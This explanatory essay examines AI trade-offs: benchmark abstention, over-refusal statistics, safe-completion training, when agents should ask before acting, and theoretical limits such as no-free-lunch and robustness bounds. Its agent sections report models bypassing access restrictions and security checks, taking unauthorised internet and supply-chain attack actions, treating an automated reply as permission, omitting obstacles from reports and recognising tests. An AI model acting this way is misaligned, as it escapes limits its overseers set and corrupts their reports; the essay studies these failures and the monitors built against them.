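Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the test's net score as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to t = 0.5. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13.

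The table shows later results. The published scores don't include the share of wrong answers, but it follows from them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, version 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, version 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 54 |

In April, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy but third on net score, because it guessed so often. The other two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that drops questions that had become too easy. They show that the best available trade-off between right and wrong answers has improved. Gemini 4 Carbon gave about as many right answers as GPT-5.5 had and roughly an eighth as many wrong ones, on a harder set of questions. GPT-5.5 could have matched that by raising its threshold for answering only if it had been able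 to identify nearly all its own errors.

Of the two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more questions per hundred right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. Fable is the better choice for someone who would act on an answer with a one-in-three chance of being right, and Carbon is better for someone who needs more certainty.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct. On its own, this metric favors models that abstain, since a model that never answers scores 0%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%.

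### Refusal as the same problem

A model that refuses a request is also choosing between two errors, but now the worry is harm instead of falsehood. It can help someone do damage, or it can turn away someone with a harmless purpose, which is *over-refusal*. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, b the benefit of helping if it is harmless, and h the damage from helping if it isn't. Refusing is better when

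q > b/(b + h)

If answering a harmful request would do 99 times as much damage as answering a harmless one would do good, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1%. Just above that threshold, about 99 of every 100 refusals turn away someone harmless, even though refusing is the right policy. So some over-refusal doesn't show that the threshold is badly set.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, measured both errors in 32 models of that time. They had one model write harmful requests and turn them into harmless ones that looked similar, then had three other models vote on whether the results were safe. The main comparison used about 1,000 hard harmless requests and 600 toxic ones. Models that refused more of the toxic requests also refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Over three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals of the hard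 harmless requests fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last version refused only 62% of the toxic ones. (The hard set contains only requests that several leading models had already refused, so ordinary users would have met far fewer refusals.)

A correlation across models can't establish a trade-off, but the same paper also reports a test that changed one setting, adding a standing instruction to be helpful and safe to four models. All four then refused more toxic requests and more harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused roughly 35% more toxic requests and 55% more harmless ones. Mistral Large had a much better ratio, refusing about 20% more toxic requests and 10% more harmless ones. The GPT-4 models refused about as few harmless requests as the last GPT-3.5 Turbo and were considerably safer, so better models could reduce one error without increasing the other.

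*SSP-Bench* (2026) still reports a rank correlation of 0.836 on a newer set of models and prompts. But a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors, so it can stay high while both kinds of error shrink.

### Safe completions

Older safety training taught a model to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of this approach in OpenAI's o3. The model gave full details of the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when slightly different wording made the same question sound malicious.

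Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response instead. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores its safety s and another its helpfulness h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

As an illustration with invented scores, suppose the reward for answering a risky request is the response's helpfulness (h) multiplied by its safety (s). A complete answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, which gives a reward of 0. A flat refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, which gives 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, so it gets the highest reward, 0.6. Training therefore favours the general answer, which wasn't an option under the older approach of either complying or refusing.

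The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in this part of their training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On prompts with an unclear purpose, the new method made responses safer and slightly more helpful. On openly malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale and overall safety was similar, though safety fell slightly on requests about illegal activity. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the old model's. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%.

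GPT-5 Thinking also scored higher than o3 on both measures. Its safety score was 9 points higher on ambiguous prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but the two models differ in much more than safety training. The remaining unsafe responses were also less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

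OpenAI was testing its own method here. Some of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, which gives 1 point for a bare refusal and 2 for a refusal with safety advice. The paper also scores helpfulness only on safe responses, and its headline results don't include an over-refusal rate to compare with OR-Bench's. The controlled comparison is still good evidence that training can reduce harm on ambiguous requests without making the model less helpful.

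### A shopkeeper's question

One borderline request in the OR-Bench paper comes from a small shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A model that reacts to the word "shoplifting" will refuse, even though describing common methods and how staff can spot them would help the shopkeeper and tell a thief little. The conflict between safety and helpfulness here comes from misreading the request, so better understanding removes it.

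Suppose the sender also wants to know exactly how thieves defeat one type of security tag. In an invented example, 95 shopkeepers and 5 thieves send this same message. A detailed answer is worth 1 unit to each shopkeeper and lets each thief do 10 units of damage. A general answer is worth 0.8 units to each shopkeeper and lets each thief do 1 unit of damage.

| Response to all 100 | Total value |
|---|---|
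| Refuse | 0 |
| Detailed answer | 45 |
| General answer | 71 |
| Detail for shopkeepers, refusal for thieves | 95 |

A model that understands the request and its risks can get from 0 to 71, and a better general answer might add a little more. But no model, however intelligent, can reach 95 from the message alone, because the text is identical in all 100 cases. It would need other evidence of who is asking, such as proof that the sender runs a shop, and 95 honest people would then have to supply it.

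## Caution in acting: when an agent should ask, wait or stop

An agent must repeatedly choose between acting on its best guess and interrupting someone to ask, for example before it deletes a folder or pays an invoice. Answering an agent's question takes effort, as when a sender has to prove that they run a shop.

### The price of a question

Let p be the chance that an action is a mistake, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. To keep the average cost as low as possible, the agent should ask when

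p × L > c

Suppose a mistake takes 1,000 minutes to repair and a question takes 5 minutes of somebody's time. If the chance of a mistake is 2%, acting without asking loses 20 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 0.2%, it loses only 2 minutes on average, so the agent should go ahead. At 0.5%, the two options lose the same amount of time on average.

This assumes the answer always exposes the mistake. If a hurried user notices only a fifth of mistakes, a question in the 2% case saves 4 minutes on average but takes 5. Questions are worthless if users approve everything without reading it, and an agent that asks constantly probably encourages them to do so.

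Small risks also add up over a long job. An agent that takes 200 actions, with an average 0.2% risk of a mistake on each, has a 33% chance of making at least one. In the table, 20 of those actions account for 95% of the risk. All figures in the table are in minutes.

| Policy | Time spent on questions | Average loss from mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
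| Ask about the 20 riskiest actions | 100 | 20 | 120 |

The last policy is far better than the others, but it requires the agent to be able to tell which actions are risky.

### Stronger agents can lose more

Skill lowers p, but people tend to give a skilled agent more access, which raises L. If p falls from 2% to 0.2% while L rises from 1,000 minutes to 10,000, the average loss is still 20 minutes and the agent should still ask. If the agent can now reach a company's whole database and L is 100,000 minutes, the average loss is 200 minutes, and the agent has more reason to ask than the less skilled one did. An operator therefore needs to know L as well as whether rates of rule-breaking in customer-service tests are falling.

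A model's own abilities can raise L too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, on a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This suggests that an agent built on either Astra model could damage systems that Sol could not have reached. The test doesn't prove that the Astra models could break into any well-protected company, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

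### Waiting before an irreversible act

Sometimes an agent has a question that nobody can answer yet. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions such as whether to build on a natural area, when building is irreversible and the value of the untouched land may become clearer later. They showed that the expected gains from an irreversible choice must exceed the expected losses by enough to make up for losing the chance to use what one learns later.

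In an invented example, an agent can delete an old archive, which would save 10 units of storage costs a week for two weeks. There is a 10% chance that someone will need the archive in the second week, in which case losing it would cost 150 units. By the end of the first week, the agent will know whether anyone will need it.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Never delete | 0 |
| Delete now | 20 − 15 = 5 |
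| Wait a week, then delete if nobody needs it | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

Deleting the archive now is better than never deleting it, so an agent that compared only those two options would delete it. Waiting a week is better still, even though it gives up that week's savings. The benefit comes entirely from what the agent learns while waiting. If it learned nothing, deleting in the second week would save 10 and lose 15 on average, so it would do best to keep the archive, for a value of 0. Economists call the difference between this 0 and the value of 9 when the agent does learn the *quasi-option value*.

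If a backup reduced the loss from restoring the archive from 150 units to 20, deleting now would be worth 18 on average and waiting would still be worth 9, so the agent should delete now. Making actions reversible therefore lets an agent act quickly without giving up safety, provided that the backup works and takes few resources.

Waiting is sometimes riskier than acting. If an intruder is copying customer records, every minute of delay does harm that nobody can undo. An agent guarding the network should cut the connection first and ask afterwards, if it has permission to do so and reconnecting is easy.

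### How people supervise agents in practice

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) has the best data on how often agents stop and how often people stop them. Anthropic analysed use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A *turn* in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

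The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were also changing how they worked.

New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step in advance to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. (It might also reflect harder tasks, as the company acknowledges.)

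Under the ask-or-act rule, that switch makes sense for reversible work. A programmer can discard a bad edit, so L is small and checking every edit in advance wastes time. But interrupting an agent can't undo an email it has already sent to a customer. Anthropic used a model to classify tool calls, and it classed only 0.8% as irreversible. That is reassuring, but the model could be wrong, and the rarest actions can do the most damage.

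Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it chose to stop, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to seek approval before an action in 11%. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). The agent might have avoided some of those interruptions by asking first.

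To judge whether an agent asks at the right times, a developer would need to count both its needless questions and the harmful actions it takes without asking. The developer could give the agent some jobs it can safely finish alone and others that include a decision the user should make. An agent that asks about everything would take few harmful actions without asking, but it would ask many needless questions. Anthropic's study counted neither, and the company accepts that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The study's data, which end in early 2026, therefore describe how people and agents share control, but not how much harm the questions prevented.

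### Permission is not a matter of confidence

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to correct a typing error on a website. The agent notices that some prices in the payment database look wrong, and it is 99.99% sure it can fix them. If a mistake would waste 1,000 minutes, acting loses 0.1 minutes on average, far less time than asking would take. But nobody gave the agent permission to change the prices. The owner may have agreed on them with a supplier, or may want to make that decision personally.

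The agent should use p × L > c only to choose among actions it has permission to take. Adding the harm of overstepping to L would not reliably prevent overstepping, because the agent would have to estimate that harm itself and might underestimate it. Someone who sets a limit usually wants it to hold even when the agent calculates that crossing it would be better. If the limits are unclear, the agent can ask about those as well.

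An agent can be unsure whether an action will work and still have permission to try it. For example, an agent with a disposable copy of a program may try a hundred doubtful repairs without asking anyone.

AISI's tests of cheating on security exercises show that models can recognise that an action is forbidden and still take it. According to The Decoder, the models called their own behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases, and even when they acknowledged a forbidden action, they often described it as permitted. Claude Mythos Preview treated its exceptions as acceptable. GPT-5.6 Sol usually rejected unauthorised actions but still took them occasionally. A better understanding of the rules might help Mythos Preview, but understanding evidently did not stop Sol when it had already recognised that an action was off limits.

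### What happened when persistence increased

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model that could work on one problem for a very long time. The model had disproved a geometry conjecture posed by Paul Erdős, but the same persistence caused trouble in other work. In one test, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal channel, while the public benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, and published its work.

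Earlier models that met such a barrier stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI attributes this to their being less persistent, so they may have been no more inclined than the new model to respect the limit. In another case, the new model deliberately worked around a security check and openly disclosed that it was doing so.

OpenAI paused access, built tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training the new model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and began adjusting the monitor, which it had deliberately made strict at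 first, to reduce needless interruptions.

The same month, agents in AISI's own security tests took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The problem therefore affected more than one company's models, but there were too few incidents to establish which model is worse. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

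Unclear instructions may have contributed. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were allowed to do with open internet access. AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. An agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation will set L close to zero, so no threshold for asking will protect the people it affects.

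### Two tests that disagree about GPT-6 Astra

AISI later examined this behaviour in a simulation, with the models' protective filters switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did.

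Those rates depend on both willingness and skill, because a model that tries and fails isn't counted as completing an attack. Skill can't be the whole explanation, though, since AISI also found a higher rate of unauthorised attack activity in general. Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the other two models never did, yet it overstepped the most. It received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission improves a decision only if someone with the authority to answer does so, and if the agent acts only when the answer is yes.

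In OpenAI's own test, the models ranked in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond an authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour.

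Both rankings could be correct. OpenAI designed its test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so the test checks for a known kind of failure. Astra may have learned to avoid that kind without learning to respect limits in general. The system card cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. AISI also used past incidents, but in a different scenario, and concluded that finding entirely new kinds of failure remains an unsolved problem.

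Clearer instructions greatly reduced violations in simulated security tests of Astra. MindStudio, a software vendor, relays figures showing that Astra left the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) after researchers made the rules more explicit. Most of the violations therefore depended on how the researchers had worded the limits, though unclear wording is a weaker excuse for the two that occurred under the more explicit rules.

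### A trade-off or a training failure

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model was less prone to what the company called laziness, such as giving up when a task became hard, but fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users accurately what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations.

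*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". The quotation doesn't specify what trades off against what. One model becoming more persistent and less restrained could reflect a real trade-off or a training run that went wrong.

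Training could produce this pattern even if persistence and respect for limits don't necessarily conflict. Suppose, in an invented example, an agent can finish 70 of 100 tasks if it respects its limits and 90 if it ignores them. If training rewards only finished tasks, at one point each, ignoring the limits earns 20 extra points, so training will encourage it. If a checker catches half of the 20 violations, a penalty of more than 2 points for each one caught makes ignoring the limits score lower than respecting them. The agent can then learn to persist within its limits.

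It will still finish 20 fewer tasks, but this is a loss only if all finished tasks count, because the person who set the limits didn't want the work done that way. The loss is real when that person would have agreed to an exception. The agent can't always tell from its instructions when they would have agreed, so it has to take time to ask or give up something useful. Better training can help it ask fewer and better questions but, as with the identical messages from shopkeepers and thieves, it can't make every question unnecessary.

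The direct test of a trade-off would be an experiment that varies only persistence and measures restraint, and OpenAI hasn't published one. The indirect evidence mostly suggests faults that developers can fix. Training a model to remember its instructions improved its behaviour over long runs, though OpenAI doesn't report whether the model then solved fewer problems. Better grading during reinforcement learning was among the changes behind GPT-6 Astra, which was more capable than Sol and stayed within scope more often on OpenAI's tests. AISI's opposite result is the main reason to doubt that the improvement is general.

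OpenAI went on to release a different successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. According to its system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work. If those tests are accurate, OpenAI made the model more capable without making it less restrained.

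The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests may be a less reliable guide to its behaviour in use. It was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That weakens the kind of supervision experienced users rely on, because they can't watch an agent and step in when needed unless they know it has run into trouble.

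## The argument that trade-offs are unavoidable

It is tempting to see a general law behind all these conflicts, under which no system could ever be fast, dependable, inventive, adaptable and careful at once. An argument for such a law needs four premises:

1. The system's resources are finite.
2. The properties draw on the same resource.
3. The system is already on its Pareto frontier, so it wastes nothing.
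4. Greater capability neither adds resources nor separates the demands on them.

If all four hold, improving one property must worsen another, both now and in every later system.

### Testing the premises

Every physical system has finite resources, but they may still be enough to avoid a trade-off. Suppose a system divides a budget of points between speed and accuracy, and neither improves beyond 10 points. With 12 points the system has to choose, but with 20 it can have both in full. In noughts and crosses, for example, a small program can store the best move for every position, so it plays instantly and never makes a mistake. Some conflicts would remain even with unlimited resources. If a thief sends exactly the same message as a shopkeeper, no amount of computing power can tell them apart from the message alone.

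The second premise fails when a system can handle the demands separately. An old task and a new one conflict if they share a single weight, but not if the model has a second weight and a marker showing which task it is doing. Each property still has its own limit, but improving one does not worsen the other. Some properties also improve together. For example, understanding a question about shoplifting better makes a model both safer and more helpful.

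Many real systems don't satisfy the third premise. For example, with the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored best and cost least at maximum effort. Such a system can improve on both properties until it reaches the frontier, where there may still be a trade-off.

The fourth premise is what makes the conclusion permanent. In the diffusion model, doubling the drift reduced errors and sped up decisions. If greater capability can have the same effect, a trade-off remains at each level of capability, and users of a better system still have to choose between quick and careful settings. But the better system's quick setting may be more accurate than the old system's careful one.

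### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, a family of results that David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, seems to support the general law even though it doesn't involve resources. In the version for learning, every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen cases if the average weights all possible problems equally.

Suppose a lamp has been on for three evenings, and two learners predict its state on the next two evenings. One expects it to stay on, and the other expects it to be off both evenings.

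| What happens next | Accuracy of "on, on" | Accuracy of "off, off" |
|---|---|---|
| On, on | 100% | 0% |
| On, off | 50% | 50% |
| Off, on | 50% | 50% |
| Off, off | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Any other prediction would also average 50%. All four outcomes fit the first three evenings equally well, so giving them equal weight makes the past useless for prediction.

Now suppose the lamp's owner usually leaves it on, so that "on, on" has a 70% chance and the other outcomes have 10% each. The first learner then averages 80% and the second 20%. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. He uses the equal weights as a mathematical tool and does not claim that all problems are equally likely in the real world.

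Wolpert also warns that unequal weights don't by themselves show which learner to use. If "off, off" had the 70% chance, the second learner would do better. His example is cross-validation, in which a researcher tests several methods on held-back data and keeps the best. Averaged over all possible problems, keeping the *worst* method would do just as well. Hardly any scientist would do that, so scientists must share some assumption about the world, though Wolpert says nobody has yet formalised it.

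Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition under which all search methods perform equally well on average across a set of equally likely problems. The set must be closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a problem's values among its inputs always produces a problem in the set. With ten inputs and yes-or-no values, there are 1,024 problems and about 10^308 possible sets of them, but only 2,047 sets meet the condition. Igel and Toussaint argue that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

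Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe the structure of real problems in terms of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. A random string of bits has less than a 1 in 500,000 chance of having a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself, whereas real datasets compress a great deal. The researchers rearranged tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into images, gave them to networks designed for photographs, and proved that these networks would still predict new cases well. Both GPT-3 and untrained language models favoured simple number sequences. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple solutions can handle many kinds of problem, with little data or a lot.

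Wolpert had already objected that arguments of this type merely assume a world that favours simplicity. He is right that past data can't prove that future data will be compressible. But a developer only needs the tasks at hand to have structure, and there is strong evidence that they do. One learner could therefore beat another on every problem anybody will ever pose, and lose only on problems without a pattern. The theorem doesn't cover speed, caution or consistency.

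### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers disagreed in public about whether any intelligence is general, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. One of them, Yann LeCun, argued on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only appears general to us. People are bad at chess, for instance, because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

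Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he called brains "extremely general", because their architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

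LeCun's chess example illustrates well how finite memory limits performance. It doesn't show that people lack generality, though, because someone who plays chess badly can also learn law and carpentry, which a chess program can't. Hassabis's appeal to computability is weaker than his point about invention. A 1980s home computer could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, and assuming unlimited resources removes the limits LeCun was talking about.

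LeCun and Hassabis disagree partly about which tasks count. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks. People look narrow if the distribution includes every conceivable task, but broad if it includes mostly the tasks that people set themselves. Two systems with the same average may still fail differently, one only on the hardest tasks and the other on trivial ones, so Dhar and colleagues also measure how success falls as tasks get harder. Since LeCun and Hassabis both accept some specialisation, the remaining empirical question is how much a system must give up on the tasks that people want done.

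### Bias, variance and double descent

Statisticians have their own reason to expect that a model can't be both flexible and steady. For squared error,

average error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. In the example of the running average that followed a drifting value, the lag was a bias, and raising the update rate reduced it but increased the variance.

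Textbooks used to teach that adding parameters to a model lowers its bias but raises its variance, so the error first falls and then rises, and a medium-sized model is best. On this view, a very large model should be erratic.

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described *double descent*, in which a model's error on new data falls again as the model grows past the size needed to fit its training data exactly. In an invented example, a program learns from 100 examples to predict a quantity that depends on 200 independent inputs, each following a bell curve. Ten strong inputs account for half of the quantity's variation, and the other 190, all equally weak, account for the rest. The program uses the strong inputs first. If many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, it chooses the set with the smallest weights.

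| Inputs used | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 3.2 |
| 110 | 2.9 |
| 150 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 0.50 |

With about 100 inputs, hardly any set of weights fits the examples, and the weights must be extreme to compensate for the effects of the inputs the program leaves out. With 200 inputs, many sets of weights fit, and the smallest of these are moderate.

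The equation for bias and variance holds in every row, but variance doesn't have to rise with the number of parameters. A well-chosen penalty on large weights removes the peak. The largest model isn't always the most accurate. If the ten strong inputs accounted for 90% of the variation, the ten-input model would have an error of 0.11 and the full model 0.50. The trade-off between bias and variance is therefore not a general reason to expect large models to be unsteady, though double descent doesn't guarantee that they will be accurate.

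### A proved conflict between accuracy and robustness

Image classifiers can make mistakes when someone changes each pixel so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Developers can reduce these mistakes by training on altered images, but this usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that this loss is unavoidable for one invented task.

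In their task, every case belongs to one of two classes. One strong clue points to the right class 95% of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak clues, each nearly useless alone, with an average value of +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them cancels most of the noise and identifies the class 99.9% of the time. But if an attacker shifts each weak clue by just 0.06, so that it looks as if it came from the other class, the average is right only 0.1% of the time.

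A classifier could ignore the weak clues and be right 95% of the time with or without an attack. If it wants higher accuracy on ordinary cases, it has to use the weak clues. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if p is the reliability of the strong clue and the classifier has an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δp/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary cases can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%.

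The proof depends on inputs from two classes, A and B, that look identical. In 95% of A cases, the strong clue correctly points to A, and after the attack the weak clues point to B. Ordinary B cases with a misleading strong clue look the same, but they make up only 5% of B. A classifier that answers A for these inputs is right about the attacked cases and wrong about the ordinary ones, so each percentage point of accuracy lost on ordinary inputs can gain at most 95/5, or 19, points under attack. More training data would not change this, because the inputs would still be identical.

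*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that such an attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. For example, if the strong clue was already misleading, every clue points to the other class after the attack, so the original label is no longer the sensible answer.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real images don't have this problem because their classes lie far apart. If every image in one class differs from every image in another by at least 2r in some pixel, a classifier that picks the nearer class stays correct as long as every pixel changes by less than r. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the two closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while the usual attack changes pixels by at most 0.031. The classes in three other image sets were also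 far enough apart, except for a few duplicates and very noisy images.

This measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. If someone drew 50,000 cases from the invented task with 10,000 weak clues, the closest two from opposite classes would typically be more than 4 units apart, far more than the attack's 0.06. With thousands of noisy clues, any two cases will differ a lot in at least one of them. The sample would therefore pass the separation test, even though no classifier for that task can be both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish separation for the whole distribution.

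Human performance is better evidence that the conflict is partly avoidable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that correctly classified 74% of CIFAR-10 images that had been altered to fool it. From a small study, the researchers estimated that people would classify about 90% correctly, and that the other 10% no longer matched their labels. The images therefore contain enough information to do much better than 74%, but probably not to reach 100%. The researchers also estimated that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips, even with unlimited data.

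### Robustness needs parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, identified one resource that robustness requires. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples, each described by d numbers, more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. The steepest slope of its output must then be at least roughly

√(nd/p)

A steep slope means that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. With d = 100, a model with one parameter per example must have a slope of at least about 10. To bring that minimum down to 1, it needs 100 parameters per example. A small model can fit the data or be smooth, but a large enough model can do both. (A large model isn't automatically smooth, since the law only sets a minimum.)

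Bubeck and Sellke roughly estimated that a robust model for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in robust networks at the time. They call the estimate highly speculative because it depends on the effective dimension of photographs, which nobody knows well. Their proof also assumes noisy labels, and its conclusion doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the model fits the noise. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves versions of the law for further kinds of data and for models with several outputs.

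In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a tenfold increase in model size reduced the success of attacks on 36 vision models by 13.4% on average, compared with 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data. This is consistent with the idea that size matters, but the attacks were mostly corruptions and changes of style, not the worst-case changes that the law covers.

Training methods also affect both accuracy and robustness. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 gave 93.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack. A robust method called TRADES gave 84.5% and 48.6%. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised those figures to 84.7% and 52.3%, so TRADES without dropout can't have been on the frontier.

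*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from 2018 to 2024 with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones, in a tougher test than Yang and colleagues used. Both figures are much higher than in 2020. Yet robust models still trail ordinary models of the same or a similar design by 3.5 to 17.5 points on average, depending on the test, and only two of the 186 beat their ordinary counterpart, both by about 0.4 points. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) also describes the trade-off as hard to handle, though it credits extra unlabelled images with moving the frontier outwards. Extra images could not do that if the conflict came only from identical inputs, as it does in the invented task.

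### Claimed limits for language models

Mohsin and colleagues make the broadest claim that scale can't remove the conflicts in language models. They list five limits, which concern hallucination, long contexts, reasoning, document retrieval, and combining text with images. They conclude that failures grow with capability.

Their proofs support much less than this. The first shows that every model fails on some question, counting "I don't know" as a failure, but it doesn't show how often models fail. They then claim that every model fails on infinitely many questions, but the printed proof assigns question k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so each model gets only one question on which it must fail. Going through the models repeatedly (0, then 0 and 1, then 0, 1 and 2, and so on) would repair the proof. Even then, the share of questions a model fails could approach zero,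 and the proof defines the right answers so that they contradict the models.

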